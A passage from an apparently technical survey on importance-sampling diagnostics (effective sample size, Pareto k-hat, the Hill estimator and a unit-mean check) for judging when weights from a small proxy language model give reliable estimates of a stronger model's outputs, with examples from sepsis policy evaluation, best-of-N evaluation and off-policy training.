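Even equal weights don't guarantee a useful estimate. Suppose the proxy and the strong model are identical, and one completion in 10,000 is harmful. A batch of 1,000 rollouts has an ESS of 1,000, but about 90% of such batches contain no harmful completions and give an estimated rate of zero. The ESS is still correct, because sampling directly from the strong model would do no better. ESS measures how many samples the batch is worth after accounting for the mismatch between the models, and a developer still has to check whether that number is enough for the question.

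### Other measures of unevenness

*Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (Martino, Elvira and Louzada, 2016) treats the formula as a measure of distance instead of a variance ratio. If $\bar{w}_i$ is a rollout's share of the total weight, then $1/\widehat{\mathrm{ESS}} - 1/N$ equals the squared Euclidean distance between the actual shares and equal shares. Other distances give other versions of the ESS. The table applies several of them to the four rollouts from the first section, whose weights are 0.8, 1.1, 1.2 and 50, and to the same batch with the last weight reduced to 5.

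| Measure | Formula | Last weight 50 | Last weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share | $\max_i \bar{w}_i$ | 94% | 62% |
| Inverse of the largest share | $1/\max_i \bar{w}_i$ | 1.06 | 1.62 |
| Usual ESS | $1/\sum_i \bar{w}_i^2$ | 1.13 | 2.32 |
| Perplexity (exponentiated entropy) | $\exp(-\sum_i \bar{w}_i \ln \bar{w}_i)$ | 1.33 | 2.95 |
| Square-root version | $(\sum_i \sqrt{\bar{w}_i})^2$ | 1.92 | 3.43 |

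The four sample-size measures always come out in this order, from strictest to most lenient. By all four, the first batch has collapsed. For the second, a 50% threshold raises an alarm only if the measure is the inverse of the largest share, since the other three are not below 2. The largest share is also the easiest to interpret. It is always at least $1/\widehat{\mathrm{ESS}}$, where $\widehat{\mathrm{ESS}}$ is the usual ESS, so when the ESS is 2, a single rollout carries at least half of the total weight.

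All these measures depend only on the shares, so they reach their maximum when the shares are equal. If a proxy never generates an important kind of text, switching from the usual ESS to the entropy won't reveal the omission.

Elvira and colleagues suggest including the score by replacing each weight with $w_i|f_i|$ before applying the formula. This suits the plain estimate, but it can mislead when the program normalises the weights. In the batch with a weight of 50, the heavy rollout scores 0, so it drops out of the adjusted formula. The ESS rises from 1.13 to 1.92, even though that rollout is why the self-normalised estimate is 0.04 instead of about 0.5. In ETS-IS, $f$ is the exponentiated reward, so a success counts 22,026 times as much as a failure. A candidate with equal weights and one success in three rollouts then has an adjusted ESS of 1.0, which reflects the steep reward and has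 nothing to do with the proxy.

### The largest share over repeated batches

Chatterjee and Diaconis propose the largest share as a convergence test, but average it over many batches of the same size. They call this average $q_n$ and suggest 0.01 as an example threshold. They reason that when the log weights cluster around their average and the batch is too small, the total weight is of the same order as the largest weight, so the largest share stays well above zero until the batch approaches the necessary size. In the coin-tossing example, the estimated standard deviation was misleading at every size up to a million, but $q_n$ correctly showed that small batches had not converged.

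Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that $q_n$ must become small if the estimate converges, but $q_n$ can also be small when the estimate hasn't converged. Suppose a proxy generates each of a million texts with equal probability, and the strong model generates one of them half of the time. For a batch of 1,000, $q_n$ is about 0.002, which easily passes the test, yet 99.9% of batches don't contain the text that makes up half of the strong model's output.

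The test also requires many rollouts. The largest share can't be smaller than $1/n$, so a threshold of 0.01 needs at least 100 rollouts per batch. Chatterjee and Diaconis used 500 batches for each size in the coin-tossing example. A developer who could run that many rollouts at every decision would do better to use them for the estimate itself.

### Batches of three

ETS-IS uses three rollouts per candidate, so each candidate's ESS lies between 1 and 3, and the usual 50% threshold is 1.5. If two rollouts have equal weights, the third triggers the alarm only if it has more than 8.2 times the weight of either, or about 80% of the total. Even a completely collapsed batch of three has an ESS of a third of its size, whereas in the log-normal illustration with 200-token rollouts, the effective fraction of a very large batch is one in 485 million.

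The alarm is also noisy. With 200-token rollouts in that illustration, about 74% of batches of three have an ESS below 1.5, so about a quarter of the candidates pass even though their weights are useless. With 10-token rollouts, where more than a third of a large batch would be effective, about 10% of batches still trigger the alarm. A single candidate's ESS is therefore weak evidence in either direction. The number of alarms among 15 candidates is much more informative, since it would average 11 in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

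Increasing the batch size doesn't solve the problem of missing samples until the batch is large enough to contain them. In the example with a weight of 50, one proxy rollout in 1,000 is heavy. The ESS rises by exactly one with each added rollout until the first heavy one is drawn. If the thousandth rollout is the first heavy one, the ESS drops from 999 to 294, close to the correct long-run value of 29% of the batch size. About 37% of batches of 1,000 contain no heavy rollout, and their ESS is 1,000.

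### Pooling

A program with only a few rollouts per candidate can combine information across candidates, prompts or points in time, but the resulting ESS depends on how it combines them. In the earlier ETS-IS example, 44 of the 45 successful rollouts have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 50. Fourteen of the 15 candidates have an ESS of 3 and the other has 1.08, so the average is 2.87, or 96% of the maximum of 3. Pooling all 45 weights before applying the formula gives an ESS of 3.5, or 8% of the maximum of 45. The pooled figure is the better warning here, because the heavy rollout largely decides which candidate is chosen.

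Pooling the weights can also hide a collapse. If all 15 candidates had weights of 1, 1 and 50, each would have an ESS of 1.08, but the pooled ESS would be 16.2. The batch would pass a rule requiring an ESS of at least 10, although every candidate's estimate depends almost entirely on one rollout. Martino and colleagues list a property that addresses part of this problem, which is that copying a whole set of weights should leave the ratio of ESS to batch size unchanged. The usual formula has this property, so ratios, unlike raw ESS values, are comparable between batches of different sizes. Even so, the pooled ratio of 36% looks moderate, although each candidate's ratio is close to its minimum of 33%.

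Neither method detects a third error. In the earlier example of two candidates, A's three rollouts each had a weight of 0.101 and B's three each had a weight of 1, so each candidate has the maximum ESS of 3. The pooled ESS is 3.6 out of 6, which passes a 50% threshold, yet the program usually chooses the wrong candidate.

Averaging ESS over time has a similar weakness. In ETS-IS, the first block has the least reliable weights but contributes only one value to an average over blocks. The lowest ESS over time is therefore a safer summary.

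### A treatment policy with an ESS of 2

The most extreme published values for a language model come from medicine. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned to imitate how clinicians treat sepsis. Every four hours, the model proposes one of 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The full system, R-LLMC, draws eight proposals, and a separate value model picks one.

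Pei and colleagues used records of 500 intensive-care patients to estimate how well such policies would work, without treating anyone. The policy under test takes the place of the strong model, and the clinicians who treated the patients take the place of the proxy. A stay involves about ten decisions on average, and a patient's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all of them. Each ratio is limited to between 1/20 and 20. Survival counts as 1 and death as −1, with a small discount for time, so every policy's true value lies between −1 and 1.

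The main estimator is *doubly robust*. It starts from a regression model's prediction of the outcome and adds a weighted correction based on observed outcomes. The last column gives the regression model's prediction alone.

| Policy | ESS (of 500) | Doubly robust estimate (95% interval) | Regression only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the clinicians' own choices | 500 | 0.667 (0.644 to 0.691) | 0.567 |
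| R-LLMC | 1.9 | 0.881 (0.762 to 0.968) | 0.685 |
| Language model without fine-tuning | 2.1 | 0.181 (−0.281 to 1.013) | 0.308 |
| Small network that imitates clinicians | 2.5 | −0.481 (−0.819 to 0.896) | 0.583 |
| Random choice weighted by the value model's scores | 2.7 | 1.136 (0.858 to 1.341) | 0.617 |
| Uniformly random choice | 1.0 | −1.498 (−1.996 to 0.838) | 0.395 |

The true values are unknown, so nobody can measure the errors directly. But two of the five estimates with a low ESS are impossible, and a third has the opposite sign to the regression's prediction. This is good evidence that the low ESS indicated real problems. However, ESS doesn't show which estimates are worst, since one of the impossible estimates has the highest ESS of the five.

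R-LLMC is the most worrying row because nothing else about it looks wrong. Its estimate is possible and its interval is narrow, yet one patient carries 67% of the final weight. The interval comes from resampling the same 500 patients with all fitted models held fixed, so it can't account for kinds of patients missing from the records. Pei and colleagues trust R-LLMC's result more because the regression also ranks it above the clinicians, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems because the doubly robust estimate uses the same regression. The caps affected 47% of R-LLMC's ratios, and capping usually makes weights more even, so the uncapped ESS may be even lower.

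The imitation network shows how easily the weights collapse over a sequence of decisions. It learned from the same clinicians, and the caps affected only 0.19% of its ratios, but small differences at each decision multiplied over a stay. The perfect ESS in the top row is uninformative. Pei and colleagues had to estimate the clinicians' probabilities with a model, and in that row they compare the model with itself, so every weight is 1 even if the model describes the clinicians badly.

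For 571 patients at a second hospital, Pei and colleagues required a minimum ESS. They blended each policy with the model of the clinicians' behaviour until the weights of the main policies met two conditions in a validation group. At every time point, the ESS had to be at least 10% of the number of patients (and no lower than ten), and no patient could carry more than 10% of the weight. Good values early in a stay therefore couldn't compensate for a later collapse. All the resulting estimates were possible values, between 0.32 and 0.39. R-LLMC's advantage over the clinicians was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, compared with 0.214 at the first hospital. Some of that difference reflects different patients and a simpler set of treatments, but some may be due to the blending, which raises the ESS by moving each policy closer to what the clinicians already did.

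### Best-of-N evaluation with known answers

A clearer test requires a known true value. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate how accurate a model would be if it wrote $N$ answers to each question and a reward model chose the best. They use 3,973 GSM8K questions with 512 stored answers each. In each repetition, the estimator receives a label for whether one randomly chosen answer per question is correct. The researchers have these labels for all 512 answers, so they can compare each estimate with the true accuracy.

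Here the weight depends only on an answer's rank. If no two answers have the same score, an answer that beats a share $F$ of the others has a weight of about $N F^{N-1}$. For $N = 256$, an answer that beats 99% of the others has a weight of about 20, and a median answer has a weight of practically zero. The ESS therefore falls steeply as $N$ grows. All 3,973 questions count fully at $N = 1$, but the ESS is only about 25 at $N = 256$ and roughly 10 at the maximum $N$ of 512. The weight formula predicts an ESS of about 31 at $N = 256$, which is close to the measured value.

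The following results are for $N = 256$, across three language models and two reward models, with 500 repetitions each. The typical error is the root-mean-square error in percentage points of accuracy.

| Estimator | Typical error | How often the 95% interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted outcomes only | 15.6 to 19.8 | 92% to 95% |
| Doubly robust | 4.0 to 10.2 | 75% to 90% |
| Regression only | 1.3 to 9.7 | 0% |

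Estimates were clearly worse when the ESS was low. The average of the weighted estimates was within one percentage point of the correct value, but individual estimates were far off. If anything, an ESS of 25 understated their error. An average of 25 independent answers has a standard error of at most 10 points, and the actual errors were at least 50% larger. This is probably because the ESS formula describes the self-normalised estimate, while Schweisthal and colleagues divide by the number of questions, so random variation in the total weight adds to the error.

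The doubly robust estimates were closer to the truth, but their intervals were too narrow. Coverage was near 95% for most values of $N$ but fell at the largest, where few questions still carried weight. Regression without weights had the smallest typical error in all six combinations, which fits the earlier finding that leaving the weights out can work better in small samples. But its intervals never contained the true accuracy, because its error is a bias that more data doesn't reduce.

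The effect also extended to decisions based on these estimates. Schweisthal and colleagues tested a rule that chooses $N > 1$ only if a confidence bound indicates an improvement over a single answer. With one of the reward models, a larger $N$ can lower accuracy. When they raised the maximum $N$ from 256 to 512, the share of harmful choices based on doubly robust estimates rose from 12% to 24% for a Llama model and from 14% to 33% for a Qwen model.

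The ESS works well here because no weight can exceed $N$, and the model can generate any answer that best-of-N could select without it. Neither condition is guaranteed when a small proxy stands in for a large model.

### Regulating training on stale samples

Huang and colleagues use the ESS to control training while it runs. In the training run described earlier, which used texts from older versions of the model, the ESS collapsed shortly before accuracy did. They saw the same order on GSM8K and on an arithmetic puzzle, while in stable runs the ESS did not collapse. The evidence consists of training curves, with no count of false alarms, but the collapse came early enough to act on.

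Their method, VCPO, changes the learning rate $\eta$ at each update according to the current ESS. With $\rho$ for the ratio of ESS to batch size,

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \eta\, \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{\rho_{\text{fresh}}}}$$

where $\rho_{\text{fresh}}$ is the ratio during an update on texts from the current version. The rule adapts a common practice, which is to raise the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, by using the effective batch size. If the ratio drops from 1 to 0.04, the next update is a fifth of its normal size. Huang and colleagues cap the weights in the update itself but calculate the ESS from the uncapped weights, so the cap can't disguise a collapse.

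On competition mathematics, with texts up to ten updates old, VCPO reached 71.6% accuracy, close to the 72.0% from training on fresh texts only. Capping the weights without adjusting the learning rate led to the collapse described earlier. VCPO also includes a second technique for reducing noise, so its results can't be attributed to the ESS rule alone. But adding only the ESS rule to the capped method improved both stability and accuracy. This is stronger evidence than the curves, because it shows that responding to a low ESS helps.

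A high ESS does not guarantee that training is going well, and a fixed threshold may not suit every task. A constant learning rate ten times lower kept the ESS at levels similar to VCPO's, but training was slower and reached lower accuracy. In a task with tool use and up to 12,288 tokens per completion, the reference ratio $\rho_{\text{fresh}}$ was only 0.55, because the programs that write and score texts differ slightly in their numerical calculations and those differences accumulate over thousands of tokens. A 50% threshold would nearly raise an alarm on fresh samples in that task, but on the mathematics problems, where the reference ratio was 1.0, it would not raise one until half the effective samples had been lost.

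### Which readings count as evidence

A low ESS is good evidence of trouble. It is measured on rollouts the program has drawn. In the sepsis study, for example, one patient carries two thirds of R-LLMC's weight. The best-of-N and training studies both link low ESS to worse results. The main exceptions, which can be recognised in advance, are a proxy that deliberately oversamples the texts of interest and a task where even fresh samples give a ratio well below 1.

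A high ESS is much weaker evidence of health. In the example with a weight of 50, a batch of 45 rollouts has an ESS of 45 if it contains no heavy rollout, which happens 96% of the time, and about 3.3 if it contains one. A proxy identical to the strong model always gives 45. An ESS of 45 therefore raises the odds that the proxy is identical rather than mismatched by a factor of only about 1.05, whereas an ESS of 3.3 rules out an identical proxy. Worse coverage makes the evidence even weaker. If the proxy were a hundred times less likely to write the heavy texts, 99.96% of batches would have an ESS of 45.

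## Tail-index estimates as a monitor

The effective sample size summarises the weights a program has drawn. A tail-index estimate uses the same weights to predict how large the undrawn ones are likely to be. If the three largest weights in a batch are 10, 25 and 80, even larger ones are probably common enough to matter, whereas if they are 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, the weights seem to be levelling off. The standard tail-index estimate is k-hat, which comes from Bayesian statistics.

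### What the shape of the tail means

In 1975 the statistician James Pickands proved that, for a wide class of distributions, the values above a high threshold $u$ approximately follow a *generalised Pareto distribution*:

$$\Pr(w > u + y \mid w > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{k\,y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/k}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $k$ the shape. If $k$ is negative, the weights have an upper limit. If $k$ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$ and very large weights are rare. If $k$ is positive, the tail follows a power law, and far out in the tail, doubling the weight divides the share of rollouts above it by $2^{1/k}$, which is 4 for $k = 0.5$, 2.7 for $k = 0.7$ and 2 for $k = 1$. At $k = 1$, the average is infinite because weights twice as large are half as common, so every doubling adds the same amount to it.

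The average of $w^r$ is finite only if $r$ is below $1/k$, so the variance is finite only for $k$ below 0.5 and the mean only for $k$ below 1. Importance weights have a mean of 1, so their true $k$ can't exceed 1, although an estimate from a batch can. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2018) relates $k$ to the distance between the two distributions. The chi-square divergence between them is infinite when $k$ is above 0.5.

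### Pareto smoothing, step by step

K-hat is a by-product of a method that Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024) describe in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*. Given $S$ weights, the method works as follows:

1. It sorts the weights and treats the largest $M$ as the tail, where $M = \min(0.2\,S,\; 3\sqrt{S})$, rounded down. The next weight below them becomes the threshold $u$.
2. It fits $\sigma$ and $k$ to the tail with a fast approximate Bayesian procedure.
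3. It pulls the fitted shape towards 0.5, as if ten extra tail weights supported that value: $\hat{k} = (M\,k_{\text{fit}} + 10 \times 0.5)/(M + 10)$.
4. It replaces the $M$ largest weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution. The $z$-th smallest of them becomes the quantile at $(z - 0.5)/M$, but no new weight may exceed the largest original one.
5. It issues a warning if $\hat{k}$ is above $\min(1 - 1/\log_{10} S,\; 0.7)$.

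Suppose a batch of 1,000 rollouts has a threshold of 1, a scale of 1 and a shape of 0.5. The tail contains 94 weights, and smoothing replaces the three largest with 26.4, 14.8 and 11.3, so an original maximum of 50 would shrink by almost half. Smoothing reduces the variance of the estimate but adds some bias. A program can also stop after step 3 and use k-hat only as a monitor, which takes very little computation once it has the weights.

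### Where 0.5 and 0.7 come from

When $k$ is below 0.5, the variance is finite and the error in large batches shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S}$, where $S$ is the number of rollouts, so halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. When $k$ is above 0.5, the error shrinks only in proportion to $S^{k-1}$. Halving it then takes about ten times as many rollouts at $k = 0.7$ and about a thousand times as many at $k = 0.9$.

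In a real batch, estimates worsen gradually as $k$ passes 0.5. An earlier version of the work, *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* by Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2017), used simulations to measure how quickly the squared error falls as the number of samples $S$ grows. With independent samples from the target, it falls as $S^{-1}$. With smoothed weights, it fell as roughly $S^{-0.87}$ at $k = 0.5$ and $S^{-0.6}$ at $k = 0.7$. The 2017 version recommended a warning at 0.7 instead of 0.5 because the estimates were still useful between those values.

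The 2024 version adds a theoretical argument. To keep the error of the smoothed estimate at a fixed level, the number of samples has to grow roughly as

$$S \approx 10^{1/(1-k)}$$

The formula gives 100 samples at $k = 0.5$, about 2,150 at 0.7, 100,000 at 0.8 and ten billion at 0.9. Vehtari and colleagues checked it in up to 10,000 simulations with exactly Pareto-distributed weights, and the results matched closely. Solving the formula for $k$ gives the sample-size rule $1 - 1/\log_{10} S$. The base 10 is an ad hoc choice, based on a target error of about 10% and on the experiments.

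The cap at 0.7 has a different justification. Most of the smoothed estimate's error is random variation when k-hat is below 0.7 and bias when it is above. The standard error can measure the random variation, but it misses the bias however many samples there are. With 100,000 samples and a k-hat of 0.75, the estimate is probably accurate, but its standard error is unreliable.

### K-hat needs hundreds of rollouts

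The table applies the rule to several batch sizes. The last column is the approximate standard error of the fitted shape before step 3, assuming a true shape of 0.5. It uses the large-sample formula $(1+k)/\sqrt{M}$, so it is only a rough guide for small tails.

| Rollouts | Weights in the tail | Warning threshold | Influence of the value 0.5 on k-hat | Standard error of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
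| 3 | 0 | none | – | – |
| 45 | 9 | 0.40 | 53% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.50 | 33% | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 94 | 0.67 | 10% | 0.15 |
| 2,200 | 140 | 0.70 | 7% | 0.13 |

ETS-IS uses three rollouts for each candidate, which leaves no tail values to fit. The threshold formula would give −1.10, but Vehtari and colleagues intend it only for batches of ten or more.

A program could pool the 45 rollouts of 15 candidates, but k-hat would then depend more on the built-in value of 0.5 than on the nine observed tail weights. Because 0.5 is above the threshold of 0.40, a fitted shape of only 0.28 would trigger a warning. Under the log-normal model, ten-token rollouts at 0.05 nats per token have a fitted shape of about 0.27 at this batch size. A pool of 45 would therefore trigger a warning roughly half the time, even though the effective sample size of a large batch would be more than a third of its actual size.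 The pooled k-hat would also describe the mixture of candidates, so it could miss a problem with one of them.

Generating enough rollouts for every value would defeat the purpose of the proxy. With 15 candidates and four blocks, ETS-IS generates 135 rollouts per answer. At 1,000 per candidate, it would generate 45,000. K-hat is therefore more suitable for testing a pair of models in advance than for monitoring individual decisions. The advance test can use a sample of partial texts, with at least 1,000 rollouts for each.

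### Bounded weights can still look heavy-tailed

Weights for text pose a conceptual problem, because their true tail is never heavy. A model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit can produce only finitely many texts, so if the proxy gives each of them some probability, the weights have a maximum. All moments are then finite and the true tail index is zero or below. Under the log-normal model, the weights have no maximum, but all moments are still finite and the tail index is zero.

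K-hat is still informative because it describes how the weights behave at the sizes found in the batch. If the upper limit is far beyond the largest weight in the batch, the average behaves as if there were no limit. Vehtari and colleagues tested three pairs of bell-shaped distributions and found that k-hat was between 0.64 and 0.66 for all three with 100 samples. With 100,000 samples, it was still 0.66 for a pair whose true shape is positive, but it had fallen to −0.28 for a pair with bounded weights because the larger batch contained weights near the limit.

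The limit can also be too far out to affect a finite sample. In another of the paper's examples, the target is a normal distribution, the proxy has heavier tails, and each batch has 10,000 samples. The weights are always bounded, but in 1,024 dimensions the bound is about $2 \times 10^{77}$, far above any observed weight. By 128 dimensions, only a few samples had weights noticeably above zero. By 512 dimensions, the error shrank with roughly the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it would take 16 times as many samples. K-hat rose above 0.7 as the weights deteriorated, even though the true tail index was negative throughout.

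The same thing happens with long rollouts. The next table uses the log-normal model with 0.05 nats per token and 1,000 rollouts, for which the warning threshold is 0.67. The k-hat values come from fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the top 9.4% of the log-normal distribution, then applying step 3. Estimates from individual batches would vary around these values by about 0.1 for the shortest rollouts and 0.3 for the longest. The error is the root-mean-square error of the average raw weight, whose correct value is 1.

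| Tokens | Divergence (nats) | True tail index | Typical k-hat | Error of the average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| 40 | 2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 5 | 0 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| 200 | 10 | 0 | 1.7 | 700 |

For the 10-nat example in the last row, k-hat is so high because the weights span many orders of magnitude. The threshold $u$ is 0.016, the median weight in the tail is 0.08, and about 1 in 20 tail weights is above 5. Over this range, the log-normal tail is hard to distinguish from the tail of a distribution with an infinite mean.

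A larger batch reaches further into the tail, where the log-normal distribution falls off faster, so k-hat decreases, but very slowly. It would still be about 1.2 with a million rollouts, and about 0.9 with 49 billion, which is enough for a typical error of 10%. The uncapped rule gives a threshold of 0.91 for a batch of that size, which is close considering that the weights don't follow the power law the rule assumes. For text, k-hat is therefore best read as a measure of how far the batch is from a reliable average, and it shouldn't be reported as evidence that the variance is infinite.

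### The Hill estimator

The Hill estimator is an older and simpler way to estimate the tail index. It averages the logarithms of the $M$ largest weights, measured from the next weight below them:

$$\hat{k}_{\text{Hill}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \frac{w_{(i)}}{w_{(M+1)}}$$

Here $w_{(1)}$ is the largest weight, $w_{(2)}$ the second largest and so on. The formula is convenient for language models because programs already store weights as logarithms. For an exact power law it estimates the same $k$ as the Pareto fit.

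Its main weakness is that it can never be negative, so it can't show that the weights have reached a limit. It also tends to be higher than the Pareto fit when the tail is lighter than a power law. For the four lengths in the table, it would typically give 0.5, 0.9, 1.5 and 2.1, already above the warning threshold at 40 tokens. That threshold comes from experiments with the Pareto fit, so it doesn't transfer exactly to this estimate.

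In the coin-tossing example, the standard error was misleadingly small in batches of 1,000 with no sequence above 65 heads, but a tail estimate shows that something is wrong. For typical counts in such a batch, the Hill estimator with 94 tail weights gives about 1.5, far above any acceptable level. The effective sample size, only about 7 out of 1,000, also reveals the problem.

Tail estimates have a clearer advantage over the effective sample size when the weights are moderately heavy-tailed. Dhaka, Catalina and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Opportunities in High-dimensional Variational Inference*, point out that if the weights have index $k$, their $\alpha$-th powers have index $\alpha k$. The effective sample size depends on the squared weights, whose index reaches 0.7 when the weights' own index is only 0.35. The average weight may then be easy to estimate, but the batch's mean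 squared weight will usually be too low and its effective sample size too high. A k-hat between 0.35 and 0.7 is therefore a reason to distrust the effective sample size, even if the value estimate is usable.

### Weight alone or weight times score

The program averages $w(x)f(x)$, so it can also fit the tail of these products. When scores can be negative, Vehtari and colleagues fit the upper and lower tails separately and use the larger result. A self-normalised estimate also needs a reliable average weight in its denominator, so in that case they recommend using the larger of two k-hat values, one for the products and one for the weights alone.

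For scores between 0 and 1, the products can never exceed the weights, so their true tail can't be heavier. But their k-hat can be much lower if the rollouts with the largest weights score 0. A low k-hat would then be misleading for a self-normalised estimate, as in the earlier table of four rollouts, where the rollout with a weight of 50 scored 0 and pulled the estimate down to 0.04. A monitor for self-normalised estimates should always compute k-hat for the weights alone.

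Fitting the products is also difficult when few rollouts score 1. With 10,000 rollouts, the tail consists of the 300 largest products. If only ten rollouts are harmful and the harmless ones score 0, then 290 of the 300 are zero and the fit is meaningless. A developer could fit the weights of the harmful rollouts separately, but ten are far too few.

ETS-IS has the opposite problem, because a successful rollout counts 22,026 times as much as a failed one of equal weight. If nearly all the tail products come from successes, this factor cancels and k-hat measures the spread of the successes' weights. But if only 1% of 1,000 rollouts succeed, the tail contains about ten successes and 84 failures, and their products differ by a factor of thousands even if the weights are almost equal. A high k-hat would correctly indicate that the average depends on a few rollouts, but this would be due to the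 steep reward rather than the proxy.

### How k-hat performs in tests

The most direct tests compare estimates with known answers. Dhaka and colleagues averaged samples from generalised Pareto distributions and repeated the experiment 10,000 times. When the shape parameter $k$ was above 0.7, the average was usually far below the true mean, even with a million samples. This supports the threshold, but $k$ was known in advance, so the experiment did not test whether a program can estimate it from a batch.

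They also tested k-hat on *variational inference*, which approximates a complicated distribution with a simpler one. The target was a normal distribution with correlated components in 1 to 50 dimensions, and they compared different ways of fitting an approximation that treated the components as independent. When k-hat grew rapidly with dimension, estimates of the divergence also became more biased and variable, but they deteriorated only moderately when k-hat stayed fairly stable. This is encouraging for long texts, because adding tokens, like adding dimensions, multiplies small mismatches into large weights. But the distributions were smooth and had a single peak, so their tails may be easier to extrapolate than those of text.

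Vehtari and colleagues tested k-hat on real data by modelling the levels of 105 proteins in 283 breast tumours. They estimated how well each model would predict one tumour if fitted to the others, reweighting 4,000 samples from the full fit instead of refitting every time. They then refitted the models to get the correct answers. The standard errors were accurate when k-hat was below 0.7 and failed above it. There were nearly 30,000 cases for each of two types of model. K-hat exceeded 0.7 in 352 of them (about 1.2%) with one type and in 53 (about 0.2%) with the other, which was less sensitive to outliers. Refitting only these cases took 42 hours, compared with an estimated 125 days for refitting every case.

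K-hat is also used for harder problems. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (Riha, Jedhoff and colleagues, 2026) leaves out whole groups of observations and applies the same sample-size rule. Standard Pareto smoothing often gave unreliable results, because each group has its own parameters and the few samples that are plausible without the group's data get very large weights. Integrating out those parameters before computing the weights substantially improved reliability. *Importance Sampling Methods for Bayesian Inference with Partitioned Data* (Box, 2022) monitors both k-hat and the effective sample size, and reports that together they indicate where the estimates perform poorly.

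The closest parallel to a proxy model is in *An importance sampling approach for reliable and efficient inference* by Timonen, Siccha and colleagues (2022). Some statistical models require solving differential equations numerically at every step. Timonen and colleagues sample with a fast, rough solver, then compute weights with a slower, more accurate one. If k-hat is too high, the rough solver isn't close enough, and they sample again with a better one. The structure is the same as in ETS-IS, but they compute k-hat from a large set of samples before relying on the result.

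None of these tests uses weights from language models. In their 2024 survey of applications, Vehtari and colleagues list cross-validation, variational inference and several other statistical uses, but none involving language models. They suggest that k-hat could help determine when to resample in particle filters, and leave this for further study. The case for a threshold of 0.7 on text is therefore indirect. It rests partly on the general behaviour of heavy-tailed averages, which should also apply to text. The rest of the evidence comes from experiments with continuous parameters, and those results may not carry over.

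### What a high or low value leaves open

A k-hat above the threshold, computed from at least several hundred rollouts, is good evidence against the weighted estimate. It is weaker evidence about the proxy's unweighted average. Yao and colleagues note that an approximation far from the full target distribution can still give good point estimates, and that k-hat will then most likely indicate failure. This could happen often with text. Suppose the proxy and the strong model reach the same answers equally often but word their solutions differently. Over 200 tokens, the differences in wording could push k-hat well above 1, although the unweighted success rate would be exactly right.

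One could compute weights for the final answers instead of the complete texts, but Yao and colleagues advise against the equivalent approach for single parameters. The index for one parameter is never larger than the index for all of them, but a small index doesn't guarantee a good estimate. The necessary probabilities are also usually unknown. For text, the probability that the strong model gives a certain answer is a sum over every solution that leads to it, and estimating that sum is the original problem.

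A low k-hat is reassuring only if the heaviest texts belong to the same continuous tail as the ones in the batch. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that an artificial example could have a heavy tail that looks light in small batches, and cite a discrete one by Chatterjee and Diaconis. They report never seeing this in practice, except with very small batches. Language models give more reason for concern, because a proxy may almost never comply with a certain request while the strong model sometimes does. The texts that comply then form a separate group with very large weights, whose size can't be estimated from the ordinary texts. If the ordinary weights vary only slightly, k-hat will usually be low in any batch without a complying text, however much the missing texts matter.

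K-hat also stays the same when every weight is multiplied by a constant. This is useful in Bayesian statistics, where the weights often include an unknown constant. A program that compares two language models can usually compute the raw weights exactly. Those weights should average 1, but k-hat doesn't use this information.

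## Detecting what the proxy never samples

Suppose that 90% of the strong model's texts are of a kind that the proxy writes only once in a million rollouts, and that the two models agree on the relative frequencies of all other texts. Each text of that kind has a weight of 900,000, and every other text has a weight of 0.1. In 99.9% of batches of 1,000 rollouts, every weight is 0.1, so the ESS is 1,000, its maximum, and the weights have no heavy tail for k-hat to detect. If 20% of the texts the proxy rarely writes and 80% of the others score 1, and the rest score 0, the true value is 0.26. The self-normalised estimate from such a batch is about 0.80, with a standard error of 0.013, because the batch represents only the other 10% of the strong model's texts.

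The same thing happens with neural networks that sample from physical or statistical distributions. In one test in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026), the target is a mixture of eight well-separated clusters in 16 dimensions, and the proxy reproduces exactly one of them. It misses 87% of the target's probability, yet the ESS is between 97.9% and 99.6% of the batch size. Networks trained on the task found two of the eight clusters and missed 78% to 87% of the probability, with an ESS of 91% to 97%. The ESS is low for a badly trained sampler that scatters samples between the clusters, but it can stay high when a proxy fits part of the target very well and misses the rest.

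### Comparing the average weight with 1

In that test the weights contain an unknown constant, so a batch of equal weights looks the same whether the proxy covers all of the target or an eighth of it. Language models give normalised probabilities, so their raw weights should average 1. In the opening example they average 0.1, so the proxy fails this *unit-mean check*. The check takes almost no extra computation because the program has already computed the weights.

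The size of the shortfall is also informative. Let $B$ be the set of missing texts. The texts outside $B$ contribute

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[w(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{x \notin B\}\big] = \sum_{x \notin B} p_{\text{ref}}(x) = 1 - p_{\text{ref}}(B)$$

to the average. If a batch contains no text from $B$, its average weight therefore estimates the share of the strong model's output that the batch covers. In Chatterjee and Diaconis's example of a proxy that misses half of the target but passes their largest-share test, the average weight is usually 0.5.

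A standard inequality for non-negative quantities shows how strong the evidence is. If $\bar{w}$ is the average of $N$ raw weights, then

$$\Pr(\bar{w} \le 1 - t) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{N t^2}{2\,\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]}\right)$$

If the true mean squared weight is 135 or less, the chance of an average weight as low as 0.1 over 1,000 rollouts is at most 5%. The true mean squared weight is therefore above 135 with 95% confidence, so such a batch is worth at most seven or eight effective samples in the long run. But the ESS formula gives 1,000 for the same batch.

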